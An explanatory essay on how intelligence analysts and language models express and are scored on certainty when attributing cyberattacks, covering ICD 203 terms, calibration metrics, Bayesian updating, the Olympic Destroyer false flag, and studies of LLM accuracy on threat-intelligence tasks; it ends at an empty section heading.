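# Calibration of Language Models in Attribution and Intelligence Analysis

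## What is an intelligence judgment, and when is it calibrated?

Intelligence analysts draw conclusions from incomplete, secret and sometimes deliberately misleading information to help others make decisions. Attribution is the part of this work that tries to determine who is responsible for an act whose author is hidden, such as a cyberattack or a poisoning. Analysts seldom have proof before a decision has to be made, so they state how sure they are. They are calibrated if their stated certainty matches how often they turn out to be right. Over many judgments stated at 80%, for example, a calibrated analyst is right about 80% of the time. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft assessments of this kind, and their calibration can be tested in the same way.

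An analyst produces a written assessment, which may be a paragraph in the US President's daily briefing or a long estimate that many agencies have argued over for months. It mixes reported facts with analytic judgments. Suppose someone breaks into a foreign ministry's network. Technicians find that a program on one server sent files to an internet address abroad, and a friendly intelligence service reports that the same address was used in a break-in two years ago. These are reported facts because somebody claims to have observed them, though they may be wrong. The friendly service may have mistyped the address, for example, or have a reason to mislead. "The group behind the earlier break-in probably did this one too" is an analytic judgment, because it goes beyond what anyone observed. It also assumes that the group still controls the address.

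US intelligence documents use the phrases "we assess" and "we judge" to signal a judgment rather than a fact. *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017) explains this convention. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published the note alongside the agencies' findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Some judgments rest directly on collected information, while others rest on earlier judgments, whose errors can carry over unnoticed.

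### The American rules

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that was badly wrong. It attached confidence levels to its conclusions without explaining what they meant. Partly in response, Congress passed a law in 2004 that required reviewers to check whether assessments express uncertainty properly, and a 2007 directive made this a standard. The National Intelligence University (2024), the agencies' own college, recounts this history in a paper that its staff wrote in 2019 and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence later released.

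The version now in use is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203. It applies to all the US intelligence agencies and contains nine "tradecraft standards". An assessment should

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources,
2. express and explain the uncertainty of its main judgments,
3. keep the underlying intelligence apart from assumptions and judgments,
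4. assess plausible alternative explanations,
5. address what matters to the reader it serves,
6. argue clearly and logically,
7. say whether its judgments have changed since the last assessment, and why,
8. make the most accurate judgments the information allows,
9. use maps, charts and other visual material where they help.

Under the directive's standard on accuracy, analysts may not avoid a hard question to lower the risk of being wrong, and they must word their answers precisely enough that someone can check them later. To that end, the directive defines seven bands of likelihood and two permitted sets of terms for them.

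| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

No band reaches 0 or 100%, so an analyst who uses the scale never claims to be sure. The bands range in width from four percentage points for "almost certain" to 25 for "likely", so a set of "likely" judgments fits the word equally well whether 56% or 79% of them come true. ODNI requires regular reviews of finished assessments against the nine standards. The directive regulates how analysts express probabilities, but it does not require agencies to check whether those probabilities are accurate by counting how many of the "likely" judgments came true.

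### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks a conclusion is. Analytic confidence is how solid the sources and reasoning behind that likelihood are, and intelligence agencies rate it low, moderate or high. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with high confidence. Somebody who has read two newspaper articles about a foreign minister might also put the chance of the minister resigning by spring at 50%, but with low confidence, since one phone call to a well-informed source could move the figure to 10% or 90%.

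Likelihood and confidence are not wholly independent. The National Intelligence University illustrates this with an imaginary war. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and express moderate confidence in that judgment. But it makes no sense to write with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because near-certainty requires good evidence and low confidence means the evidence is poor.

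Senior readers found it confusing when analysts gave both a confidence level and a degree of likelihood, especially in the same sentence, so ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting both in one sentence.

The best-known public case is the origin of COVID-19. It is a neighbour of attribution and no more than that, since the question is how a virus first infected a human being, and there may be no culprit. But the difficulties are familiar ones: partial evidence, a government that obstructs the inquiry, and political pressure for an answer. In ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) every agency held two explanations to be plausible, natural exposure to an infected animal and an incident connected with a laboratory. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, the body that drafts the agencies' joint assessments, thought natural exposure most likely, with low confidence.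 One agency thought a laboratory incident most likely, with moderate confidence. Analysts at three more could not agree on either. (The published text repeatedly says "with low confidence" and "most likely" in one breath, six years after the ban.)

The assessment explains unusually openly why confidence was so low. The evidence lacked diagnosticity, meaning that it did little to separate one hypothesis from the other. In June 2021, analysts from across the agencies spent two days checking reports against both hypotheses. Most of the reports fitted both, and the analysts did not find the others credible. For example, several researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell ill in autumn 2019, but their symptoms could have had many causes. ODNI (2023) reports that the agencies still held that the illnesses neither supported nor refuted either hypothesis.

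That later report also named the agencies behind some of the positions. The FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident, for different reasons, and the CIA could not decide. In January 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence. *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reported that the agency had no new intelligence and had reviewed what it already held. The National Intelligence Council and four other agencies still favoured a natural origin that month, according to a memo described in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. The article is by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that sued to obtain the memo.

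The CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one. The low rating means that the basis for this judgment is thin and that modest new evidence might reverse it, not that the judgment is probably false. ODNI traced the disagreement between agencies largely to the different weight they gave to secret reporting, scientific papers and the gaps in both, so the split does not show that any agency was careless. One side leans the wrong way, but nobody can yet say which. Even if the answer became known, a single question would not show which agencies were calibrated.

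Official statements can omit these qualifications. In June 2026, ODNI released a batch of documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, and the accompanying text refers to the virus's "lab-leak origins" without giving a likelihood or confidence level. Readers who start with this release will see a lab origin stated as fact, although the agencies' assessments had treated it as an open judgment.

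Two attribution cases show how agencies use probability and confidence. Since the 2010s, American diplomats and spies have reported sudden pains and strange sensations, which the press calls Havana syndrome, and US intelligence agencies have had to judge whether a foreign adversary was responsible. In the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025), five agencies called foreign responsibility "very unlikely", which means 5 to 20% on the ICD 203 scale. Two of the five had moderate-to-high confidence in that judgment and three had moderate confidence. A sixth agency saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon against a small number of the victims, but had low confidence. Its probability was therefore several times higher than that of the other five, but it was less confident in its judgment. In the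 2016 election case, the agencies differed only in confidence. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency all judged that the Russian government had tried to help Donald Trump's chances, but the CIA and the FBI had high confidence and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

It is unclear how much readers can learn from a confidence rating. The National Intelligence University found that agencies agreed on the three labels but used different criteria for them, and that most assessments seemed to default to "moderate". A rating that rarely varies provides little information. The university even asked whether the agencies should keep confidence levels at all.

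Cybersecurity has the same problem. Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017) interviewed security specialists for *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* and found no established practice for attaching confidence to warnings about attacks. In one of their examples, an organisation receives two reports of the same threat, both rated "middle". The second report should make the reader less worried if both senders first feared the worst and then calmed down, but more worried if both first suspected nothing and then grew uneasy. The label is the same in both cases, so the reader cannot tell from it how to combine the reports. Some companies have since borrowed the government's scale. According to Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, the security firm's researchers who track attackers use a lightly adapted version, particularly for attribution.

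The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* lists several meanings in use among scholars, from the precision of an estimate to a property of the data, as in "confidence interval". Computer scientists have another meaning, the probability a model gives to its answer, which an intelligence analyst would call likelihood. The standard measures of calibration all assess confidence in the computer scientists' sense, and none assesses analytic confidence.

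### Calibration in numbers

Suppose the ministry suffers ten break-ins, and each time an analyst concludes that a neighbouring state is responsible, with a probability of 90%. Years later, it emerges that the neighbour was responsible for six of the ten. The analyst was right 60% of the time rather than 90%, so the calibration gap is 0.30.

Most analysts do not state the same figure every time. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends the idea by sorting judgments into groups with similar stated probabilities, measuring the gap in each group, and averaging the gaps with more weight for the larger groups:

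ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × | share correct in group g − average stated probability in group g |

Here N is the number of judgments and n_g is the number in group g. For the ministry's analyst there is one group, and the ECE is 0.30. The ECE ignores the sign of the gap, so it does not distinguish an overconfident analyst from an underconfident one. Overconfident and underconfident judgments within a group can also cancel out, so the result depends on the choice of groups.

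The Brier score works on each judgment separately. It takes the difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the judgment proved true and 0 if it proved false, squares the difference, and averages over all the judgments:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. For each of the six correct attributions the analyst pays (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and for each of the four wrong ones (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Had the analyst stated 60% each time, the score would have been (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the calibration gap, 0.30, and it is the price of the overconfidence. Somebody who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the confident analyst did worse than a shrug. (Squaring the difference has a further merit: a judge who wants the best expected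 score can do no better than to state the probability they really hold.)

The analyst who says 60% every time has an ECE of zero because the neighbour is behind six in ten of the ministry's break-ins. Statisticians call this figure the base rate. Anyone who knows it can be perfectly calibrated by repeating it, without opening a case file, but this doesn't help the ministry tell one break-in from another.

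A better analyst would read the files and distinguish between the cases. Suppose this analyst gives a probability of 80% that the neighbour committed each of five break-ins, and 40% for each of the other five. The neighbour committed four of the first five and two of the second. The ECE is again zero, since four out of five is 80% and two out of five is 40%, but the Brier score falls to 0.20.

| Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score |
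|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.20 |

ECE alone does not distinguish the last two analysts, which is a good reason to distrust any calibration claim that lacks a measure of how well the judge separates cases.

Ten cases is also a very small sample. An analyst whose 90% judgments come true nine times in ten will, by chance, get eight or fewer right in about a quarter of all sets of ten. Such an analyst would get six or fewer right in only about one set in eighty, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the first analyst's record. Milder miscalibration takes far more judgments to detect, and few public attributions have a settled answer.

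### Three ways to overclaim

Overclaiming means stating a conclusion with more certainty or specificity than the evidence supports. The simplest form is giving too high a probability, as the ministry's first analyst did by writing that the neighbour was "very likely" guilty when the evidence supported only "likely" on the ICD 203 scale. This kind of overclaiming will show up in the Brier score and the ECE, given enough cases with known outcomes.

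An analyst can also name too specific a culprit. As ODNI pointed out in the note on the 2016 election, attribution usually involves a series of judgments about whether the incident stands alone, who probably did it, what the motive may have been, and whether a foreign government ordered or led it. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure which group broke into the ministry. If it was that group, the analyst is 80% sure that it works for the neighbour's government, and if so, 70% sure that the government ordered this operation. The probability that all three judgments are correct is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. An analyst who gives 90% confidence to the full account, when that figure applies only to the first judgment, has overclaimed badly, even though each step was reasonable. The error will lower the analyst's score only if the grader requires the full claim to be correct, rather than giving full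 credit for naming the right country.

Finally, an analyst can rate analytic confidence too high, for example by assigning "high confidence" to a judgment that rests on one source of doubtful honesty. The stated probability may still be reasonable, and the named culprit may even be guilty. The outcome can't reveal the error, because a poorly supported judgment can still turn out to be true. Someone has to check whether the evidence justified the rating.

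An analyst who fears overclaiming may say "roughly even chance" or decline to answer even when the evidence favors one conclusion, which withholds information the reader needs. Abstaining is honest when the evidence is insufficient, as three agencies judged it to be on the origin of COVID-19 in 2021.

### Reading a language model's confidence

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers estimate the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens in its answer, from the number it states when asked how sure it is, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question many times.

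These readings need not agree. A model might name the same group in nineteen runs out of twenty and still state 70% when asked. Token probabilities attach to wording, so a model that strongly favors one group may appear uncertain because it divides the probability between two names for that group. All of these readings estimate likelihood, not analytic confidence. A model can name the same country in twenty runs out of twenty because its training text repeated an old accusation, but that agreement would not justify high analytic confidence if the case file contained almost no evidence.

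## How does evidence lead to a named attacker?

To attribute a cyberattack, a security analyst collects the traces of the intrusion, links it to other intrusions, concludes that one group carried out all of them, and then asks which government, if any, the group works for. Each step needs additional evidence and can go wrong on its own.

### From traces to a government

At the foreign ministry, the technicians start with indicators, which are technical traces such as an internet address, a domain name or the fingerprint of a malicious file (a short code computed from its contents, so that identical files have identical codes). Indicators are easy to compare but often weak, because attackers rent servers and the same address may belong to someone else next month. Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how analysts at the security company TrendAI allow for this by grading common types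 of evidence in advance, with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for how credibly the item ties to the attacker. A single internet address gets D4, while a custom-built program for loading malware gets A2 because somebody had to write it and will probably use it again.

Analysts also look at an attacker's habitual ways of working, called tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which tend to last longer than addresses. They usually describe these with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques and the known groups that have used them.

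When several incidents overlap, analysts can group them into a cluster, even if they don't know who is responsible. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, normally requires at least two related events. For example, one bank receives an email with a malicious file attached, a second bank finds the same file on its network, and a blog post links the file to a suspected phishing campaign. The analysts then have to write down why they think the connection is more than coincidence.

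Concluding that a single actor is behind a cluster requires more evidence. Unit 42 usually watches the activity for at least six months. Beyond general techniques, it examines the exact commands the attackers use and how they configure each tool and register their domains. It also looks for evidence against a single actor, such as a sudden change of methods or targets. If the evidence still points to one actor, the cluster becomes a "temporary threat group". A permanent name requires high confidence, several reliable sources and evidence about the adversary, its infrastructure, its tools and its victims. This can take years. Unit 42 tracked one set of intrusions as a cluster in 2022 and 2023, made it a temporary group in 2024 and named it Phantom Taurus in September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New China-Aligned Hackers Hit State and Telecom Sectors* (2025).

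Unit 42 calls its top level "Named Threat Actor/Country", which combines a claim about the group with a claim about the country behind it. A group might be a military unit, a contractor, or a criminal gang that a government tolerates. Comparing code can show that the same people probably wrote two programs, but not who paid them. Investigators need other evidence for that, such as intercepted messages, informants or payment records. Lin (2016) points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that naming the party ultimately responsible also raises legal and political questions. One such question is how much control over a group makes a government answerable for it.

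Even at the first step, a cluster's name can reflect suspicions about its sponsor. Unit 42 includes a tag for the suspected motive in each cluster's name. It first tracked the group it later named Phantom Taurus as CL-STA-0043, where STA stands for "state-sponsored".

Certainty should fall as an analyst moves from evidence to a named attacker, as it did in the ministry break-in, from 90% for the group to about 50% for the full account. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* treats attribution as a matter of degree, running from observed behaviour to a named party. A careful assessment gives a separate probability for each claim it makes. Certainty can rise in one case: if several groups work for the same government, an analyst can be surer of the country than of the group.

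Investigators of sabotage and influence campaigns face the same series of questions. For a disinformation campaign, they start from posts and accounts, link the accounts into a network, and look for the people running it and then for whoever directs them. They may not be able to answer every question. In 2020 the US Department of Justice charged Russian military intelligence officers over phishing emails to Emmanuel Macron's party before the French election of 2017, but the indictment attributes the leak of the party's documents to "unidentified individuals". Saboteurs can also disguise their motive. The same indictment covers NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017. It displayed a ransom note that could have led an analyst to look for criminals seeking money, but its makers could not have restored the files of victims who paid.

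Language models make influence campaigns even harder to trace. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2026) proved in *Can Adversarial Attacks by Large Language Models be Attributed?* that samples of text are sometimes not enough to identify which model wrote them, even when the list of candidate models is finite. An investigator who identified the model would still not know who had used it.

### What one clue is worth

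Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Suppose that before anyone examines the evidence from the latest break-in, the ministry's analyst gives group A a 50% chance of being responsible, group B 30%, and all other attackers combined 20%. These probabilities, called priors, might come from a record of who has attacked the ministry before. The technicians then find a particular tool on a server. In past cases, A used this tool in 60% of its operations, B in 20%, and other attackers in 10%.

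For each suspect, the analyst multiplies the prior by the rate at which that suspect uses the tool. This gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for A, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the others. The probability of A is its share of the total:

P(A | tool) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.06 + 0.02) = 0.79

The tool has raised the probability that A was the attacker from 50% to 79%. Now suppose the analyst learns that the tool leaked online last year. A still uses it in 60% of its operations, but B now uses it in 50% and others in 40%. The same calculation now puts the probability for A at 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.08), or 57%.

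The tool is still as typical of A as before, but the clue has lost most of its diagnosticity because A is now only 1.2 times as likely as B to leave it, down from three times. An analyst who asks only whether the evidence fits A will miss this change.

Copied sources cause a different error. Suppose a friendly intelligence service and a security company each tell the ministry that the intruders used the tool, and the analyst treats the reports as two independent clues. The rates then enter the calculation twice:

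(0.5 × 0.6²) / (0.5 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.1²) = 0.93

But both reports repeat the same note by the same technician. The correct probability is still 79%, and the analyst has moved from "likely" to "very likely" on the ICD 203 scale without learning anything. If there were doubt about whether the tool was really there, a second report would be useful, but only if its author had checked separately.

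| What the analyst assumes | A | B | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool turns up | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Mostly A uses the tool | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| The tool has leaked | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| One source counted twice | 93% | 6% | 1% |

If A and B both work for the neighbour's government, the second row gives a 95% chance that a group working for that government broke in, compared with 79% for A alone. Neither figure is the chance that the government ordered the break-in.

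Real analysts seldom have such exact figures. They know a group's habits only from intrusions that were caught and attributed to it, so an early mistake will distort the rates. The result also depends heavily on the priors. With priors of 20% for A, 30% for B and 50% for everyone else, the original tool would raise the probability of A to only 52%. A language model's prior may be little more than a belief about a country absorbed from its training text.

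### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled thousands of computers belonging to the organisers and one of their IT suppliers. The Olympic website went down, so visitors could not print their tickets, and the wireless network failed. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer, and within days they had found clues pointing to several possible culprits.

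Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, reviewed these clues later that month. The Israeli company Intezer had found that 18.5% of the code matched a password-stealing tool of APT3, a Chinese group. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled and patient attacker, often one working for a state.) But APT3 had built its tool from Mimikatz, a program anyone can download. Intezer had also found a function it knew only from APT10, another Chinese group. Other features resembled NotPetya. Others resembled the work of Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean, including a file name close to those used in a theft from a bank in Bangladesh and a routine that wiped only the beginning of large files. Both were publicly documented, so anyone could have copied them.

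Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and that nobody could name the attacker from the malware alone. Recorded Future, another security company, found small overlaps with many unrelated groups and suspected that somebody had planted them to confuse researchers.

The Russian company Kaspersky had meanwhile found what looked like proof. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, called a Rich header, in most of the programs they produce. It lists the tools used to build the program. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* reports that the header in the wiping component was a 100% match with earlier Lazarus malware and matched no other file known to the company. Some of its researchers were still suspicious. North Korea had little reason to disrupt the ceremony, which Kim Jong-un's sister attended. The attackers had also used "123" as a password,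 while Lazarus protected its hidden components with passwords of 30 characters or more.

Kaspersky compared the record with the wiper it was supposed to describe. According to the record, the wiper was built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's development software. But the wiper referred to a library that did not exist when that version was current, and it started with code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Somebody had copied the record from a Lazarus file. The researchers also found a second version of the wiper, apparently built after the attack had begun, with a genuine record. They think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge it.

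This is a false flag, evidence planted to make another party look responsible. Bayes' rule shows why even a perfect match can be weak evidence once forgery is possible. In the ministry's case, suppose group B plants A's tool so often that it turns up in 60% of B's operations, as it does in A's. If others still use it in 10% of theirs, the probability that A is responsible is 60% instead of 79%. Kaspersky's comparison was more diagnostic than the match because a genuine record should agree with the rest of the file, whereas a copied one probably won't. One forger could also have planted the file name, the wiping routine and the header that pointed to Lazarus, so an analyst who treated these clues as independent would have made the same mistake as counting copied reports separately.

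Exposing the forgery did not show who was behind it. Kaspersky noted that the attackers had used some services previously used by Sofacy, a Russian-language group, but it also considered that someone might be framing Sofacy, and it did not decide who was responsible. It later named the unknown actor "Hades".

According to CyberScoop, US officials went further by the end of February 2018, telling the *Washington Post* anonymously that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had carried out the attack and tried to make North Korea look responsible. In October 2020 the Department of Justice charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455. According to the indictment, the attackers had studied Lazarus malware in the preceding months to imitate it, and shortly after the attack they logged into a server in Moscow to look for news of its effects. No one could have learned this from the malware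 alone. These are still accusations, as the department itself points out in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020).

Britain published its own attribution the same day, in *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020). The National Cyber Security Centre assessed "with high confidence" that Unit 74455 was "almost certainly (95%+)" behind every attack on a list of nine. It is unclear whether the 95% applies to each attack or to the whole list. If it were exactly 95% for each attack, and the errors were independent, there would be only a 63% chance that all nine attributions were right. The errors are surely not independent, since evidence about one attack bears on the others, so one mistake could make several attributions wrong.

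### Are techniques a fingerprint?

The Olympic attackers spent months studying another group's malware. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) write in *Synthetic APTs* that AI agents might make it much easier to imitate a group's habits. In each of 20 runs, they gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 instructions drawn from the published profile of one of five Russian, Chinese and North Korean groups. The model then attacked a simulated network while another AI agent defended it. The runs covered the five groups, two networks and two defending models.

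In the ten runs on a simulated corporate network, where the attacking agents got furthest, most of the techniques they used appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating, from 55% for Lazarus to 80% for the Russian group APT29. Balassone and colleagues argue from this that an analyst could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups.

The figures do not show whether the traces resemble APT29 in particular, because the study compares each run only with its assigned group. One would also have to know how many of the same techniques appear in other groups' profiles. If 80% of them belong to APT29's profile and 78% to another group's, they hardly favour either. The imitation was also thin. Across all 20 runs, the agents used between 4 and 34% of the techniques in a profile that the network made possible, and none of them wrote custom malware, the kind of evidence that TrendAI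 grades most highly.

Balassone and colleagues also argue nearly the opposite, that the agents were too generic to tell apart. The runs opened in much the same way whichever group the agent was imitating, and differences appeared only later, if the agent got that far. This argument has better support. If many attackers start using similar agents, their techniques will converge and each technique will be weaker evidence of who used it, as with the leaked tool at the ministry. Analysts would then have to rely more on the finer detail that Unit 42 looks for, or on evidence from outside the network.

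The experiment used one attacking model, almost always within one software framework, and covered only five of the more than 140 groups in the MITRE catalogue. A preliminary trial with a different framework reproduced the profiles of two groups. The attacking model also drafted the lists of techniques from the logs, although a human checked them. Most importantly, nobody had to work out from the traces which group an agent was imitating, so the study tests the evidence used for attribution but does not show how often analysts would be fooled.

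### Why past attributions are weak ground truth

Measuring calibration requires knowing which judgments were right. For cyberattacks, public attributions by companies and governments are the obvious source of answers, but they have serious faults when used for this purpose.

Governments and security companies often use different names for the same attacker. The British government lists nine public names for Unit 74455, including Sandworm, Telebots and VoodooBear, but not Kaspersky's name, Hades. A table of synonyms would solve only part of the problem, because companies may disagree about which intrusions belong to a group. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019) explains that a research team's description of an attacker depends on what the team can see, its position and its incentives. A company sees mostly its own customers' networks, so its version of a group may cover half of what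 a competitor has found, along with some unrelated intrusions. If the answer key uses one company's name and a language model answers with another's, there may be no clear way to grade the answer.

Companies also copy one another's attributions. Hilt warns that without a structured method, analysts can too easily fall back on whatever name another vendor uses. Ten reports that blame the same group may therefore repeat a single judgment. Someone who compiles an answer key by majority vote will count them as ten separate judgments, and a language model trained on all of them might do the same.

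Retractions could repair some of this, but companies have little to gain from publishing them. After the Olympic attack, Microsoft's security team announced that the malware used a known method of breaking into Windows computers, and withdrew the claim a couple of days later. Others could check that technical finding against the file. An attribution is much harder to refute, and a company that stops believing one can stop mentioning it instead of retracting it.

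Governments often have better evidence but disclose less of it. Talos observed that organisations with intercepts or informants may be the least willing to share what they know, because they fear exposing their sources. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung studied how states name attackers. According to its report, *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, governments cite technical evidence only occasionally and give a likelihood or level of confidence in only a few cases. Without a stated likelihood, calibration can't be scored even if the true attacker later becomes known.

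The record is also selective. Under rules like Unit 42's, a group gets a name only when the evidence is strong, and the other cases remain numbered clusters. A test built from named groups will therefore leave out many cases where the model should abstain, so a model that always names an attacker will score better than it should.

Finally, the accepted attribution can change. In mid-February 2018, the published clues about Olympic Destroyer favoured China or North Korea. By October 2020, two governments had blamed Russia. A model that answered "Russia" from the malware alone might fail a test written in February 2018 and pass one written in October 2020 with the same reasoning. Such a test measures agreement with the attribution current at the time of writing.

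## Do models overclaim when they name an attacker?

Some models probably overclaim when they name an attacker, but there is little direct evidence. Researchers have tested many language models on attribution, but they have nearly always counted right answers without checking how sure the model was. One study measured calibration on a task close to attribution, but only for a single model that newer ones have since replaced. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from the errors models make in attribution tests and from calibration tests on other subjects. The attribution tests treat published attributions as the truth, even though that record has faults.

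### Finding the culprit in a report

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real threat reports, which averaged about 3,000 words and covered attacks by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020. The models had to extract from each report the group's name, the date its campaign began, the software flaws it exploited and how it got into the network. In a second task, the models saw only a group's name and description and had to supply facts about it from memory, such as its country and whether it was a criminal group, a state actor or an espionage group.

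All three models found the right group in 87 to 89% of the reports, but got both the group and the start date right in only 72 to 77%. Mezzi and colleagues could measure calibration only for GPT-4o, the only model whose token probabilities were available. They took the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer as the model's confidence in it. They repeated the test after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.

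| What GPT-4o had to give | Correct | ECE | Correct after fine-tuning | ECE after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group, from the report | 87% | 0.16 | 68% | 0.25 |
| Group and start date, from the report | 72% | 0.25 | 58% | 0.48 |
| Country, from memory | 70% | 0.19 | 60% | 0.35 |
| Type of group, from memory | 50% | 0.45 | 44% | 0.48 |

Mezzi and colleagues call the models overconfident. ECE has no sign, so it can't show this by itself, but the accuracy figures allow a rough check. A model that is right 87% of the time can be overconfident by 13 points at most, even if it is certain of every answer. The ECE for naming the group is 0.16. Unless the two figures come from different samples, GPT-4o must have been too unsure of some of its answers. (Multiplying token probabilities gives long names a lower figure than short ones, which might be the reason.)

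The last row better supports the word "overconfident". GPT-4o was right about the type of group half the time, so overconfidence could produce an ECE of at most 0.50, and the actual ECE is 0.45. The model probably gave nearly all its answers, right or wrong, a probability close to 100%. Probabilities of about 5% would produce the same ECE, but they are implausible when there were only three types to choose from. Some of the errors may be excusable, though, because a group can be both a state actor and a spy.

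The fine-tuning results need replication before anyone relies on them. They seem to show that training on examples of the task made GPT-4o both less accurate and worse calibrated. But after fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Mistral have identical accuracy figures, to two decimal places, in all nine categories of answer. This is unlikely to happen by chance with models from different companies, so someone may have copied the wrong numbers into a table. The ECE of 0.48 for group and start date is also too high to come from overconfidence alone, which could produce at most 0.42 in a model that is right 58% of the time.

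Even the sound results come from a related task, finding the attacker's name in a threat report. The report usually states who its authors think was responsible, whereas an analyst who starts from logs and malware has to work that out. The main risk is that the model picks another group that the report mentions as having used the same methods.

### Planted evidence

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, along with seven models specialised in security. Eight of the tasks concern attribution. They scored the models' answers but not their confidence, though the pattern of errors suggests where overclaiming is likely.

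One task was to choose the most plausible attacker from a list, given the techniques observed. GPT-5 was right 89% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 was right 65% of the time. Another task was to determine whether a trace was a false flag. GPT-5 scored 0.68, and several other models scored around 0.5.

These two results are on different scales. The false-flag score is an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's false-flag calls that were correct with the share of false flags it detected. If half the traces in the test were false flags, a model that answered "yes" every time would score 0.67. GPT-5's 0.68 might therefore reflect real skill or almost none, depending on how common false flags were in the test.

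The weakness matters for calibration because a false flag makes a case look easier than it is. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every attribution and usually names the right group when nobody has tampered with the evidence. If it can't recognise planted evidence, it will also state 90% when the attacker has framed another group, and it will be wrong much more often in those cases.

Meng and colleagues sorted the models' errors into three types. In the first, which they call spurious correlation, the model treats a coincidence as a link. In one case, two groups had broken in through the same flaw in F5 BIG-IP, a widely used network device. Both used an attack script that anyone could download, both rented servers from the same hosting company for a time, and one had imitated the other's habits. The model attributed both intrusions to one attacker, although the groups used different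 malware and targeted different industries. Like the leaked tool at the ministry, the script fitted the suspect but had almost no diagnosticity.

Contradictory sources were the most common problem for the general-purpose models across all the tasks. When criminals exploited the file-transfer program MOVEit in 2023, a downloader called Truebot seemed to connect the attack to a group named Silence. Later evidence pointed only to another group, Cl0p, but the model still named Silence. Sources can also disagree at the same time, as when one company attributes an intrusion to APT29 because of its techniques and another blames APT28 because of the attackers' language and working patterns. A careful analyst would lower the probability of both, but the models tended to merge such reports or pick one.

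The third type is poor generalisation. A model may have learned to associate a piece of malware with one famous group, and keep naming that group even when, according to the reference material, several groups use it. Meng and colleagues found this error in about 18% of cases for the security-specialised models and 3% for the general-purpose ones, again across all tasks. Narrow training may have made the specialised models associate malware too strongly with well-known groups.

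Meng and colleagues also tried a remedy. They changed details that they thought should not affect the answer, such as the date or the victim's industry and region, and combined the model's answers to the different versions. GPT-5's false-flag score rose from 0.68 to 0.77, while its accuracy at choosing the attacker rose by only two points. One weakness of the method is that the choice of victim is often real evidence in attribution, so a model that changes its answer when the victim changes may be reasoning well. Kaspersky's researchers treated the choice of victim as evidence when they doubted North Korea's role in Olympic Destroyer.

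### Credit for a second guess

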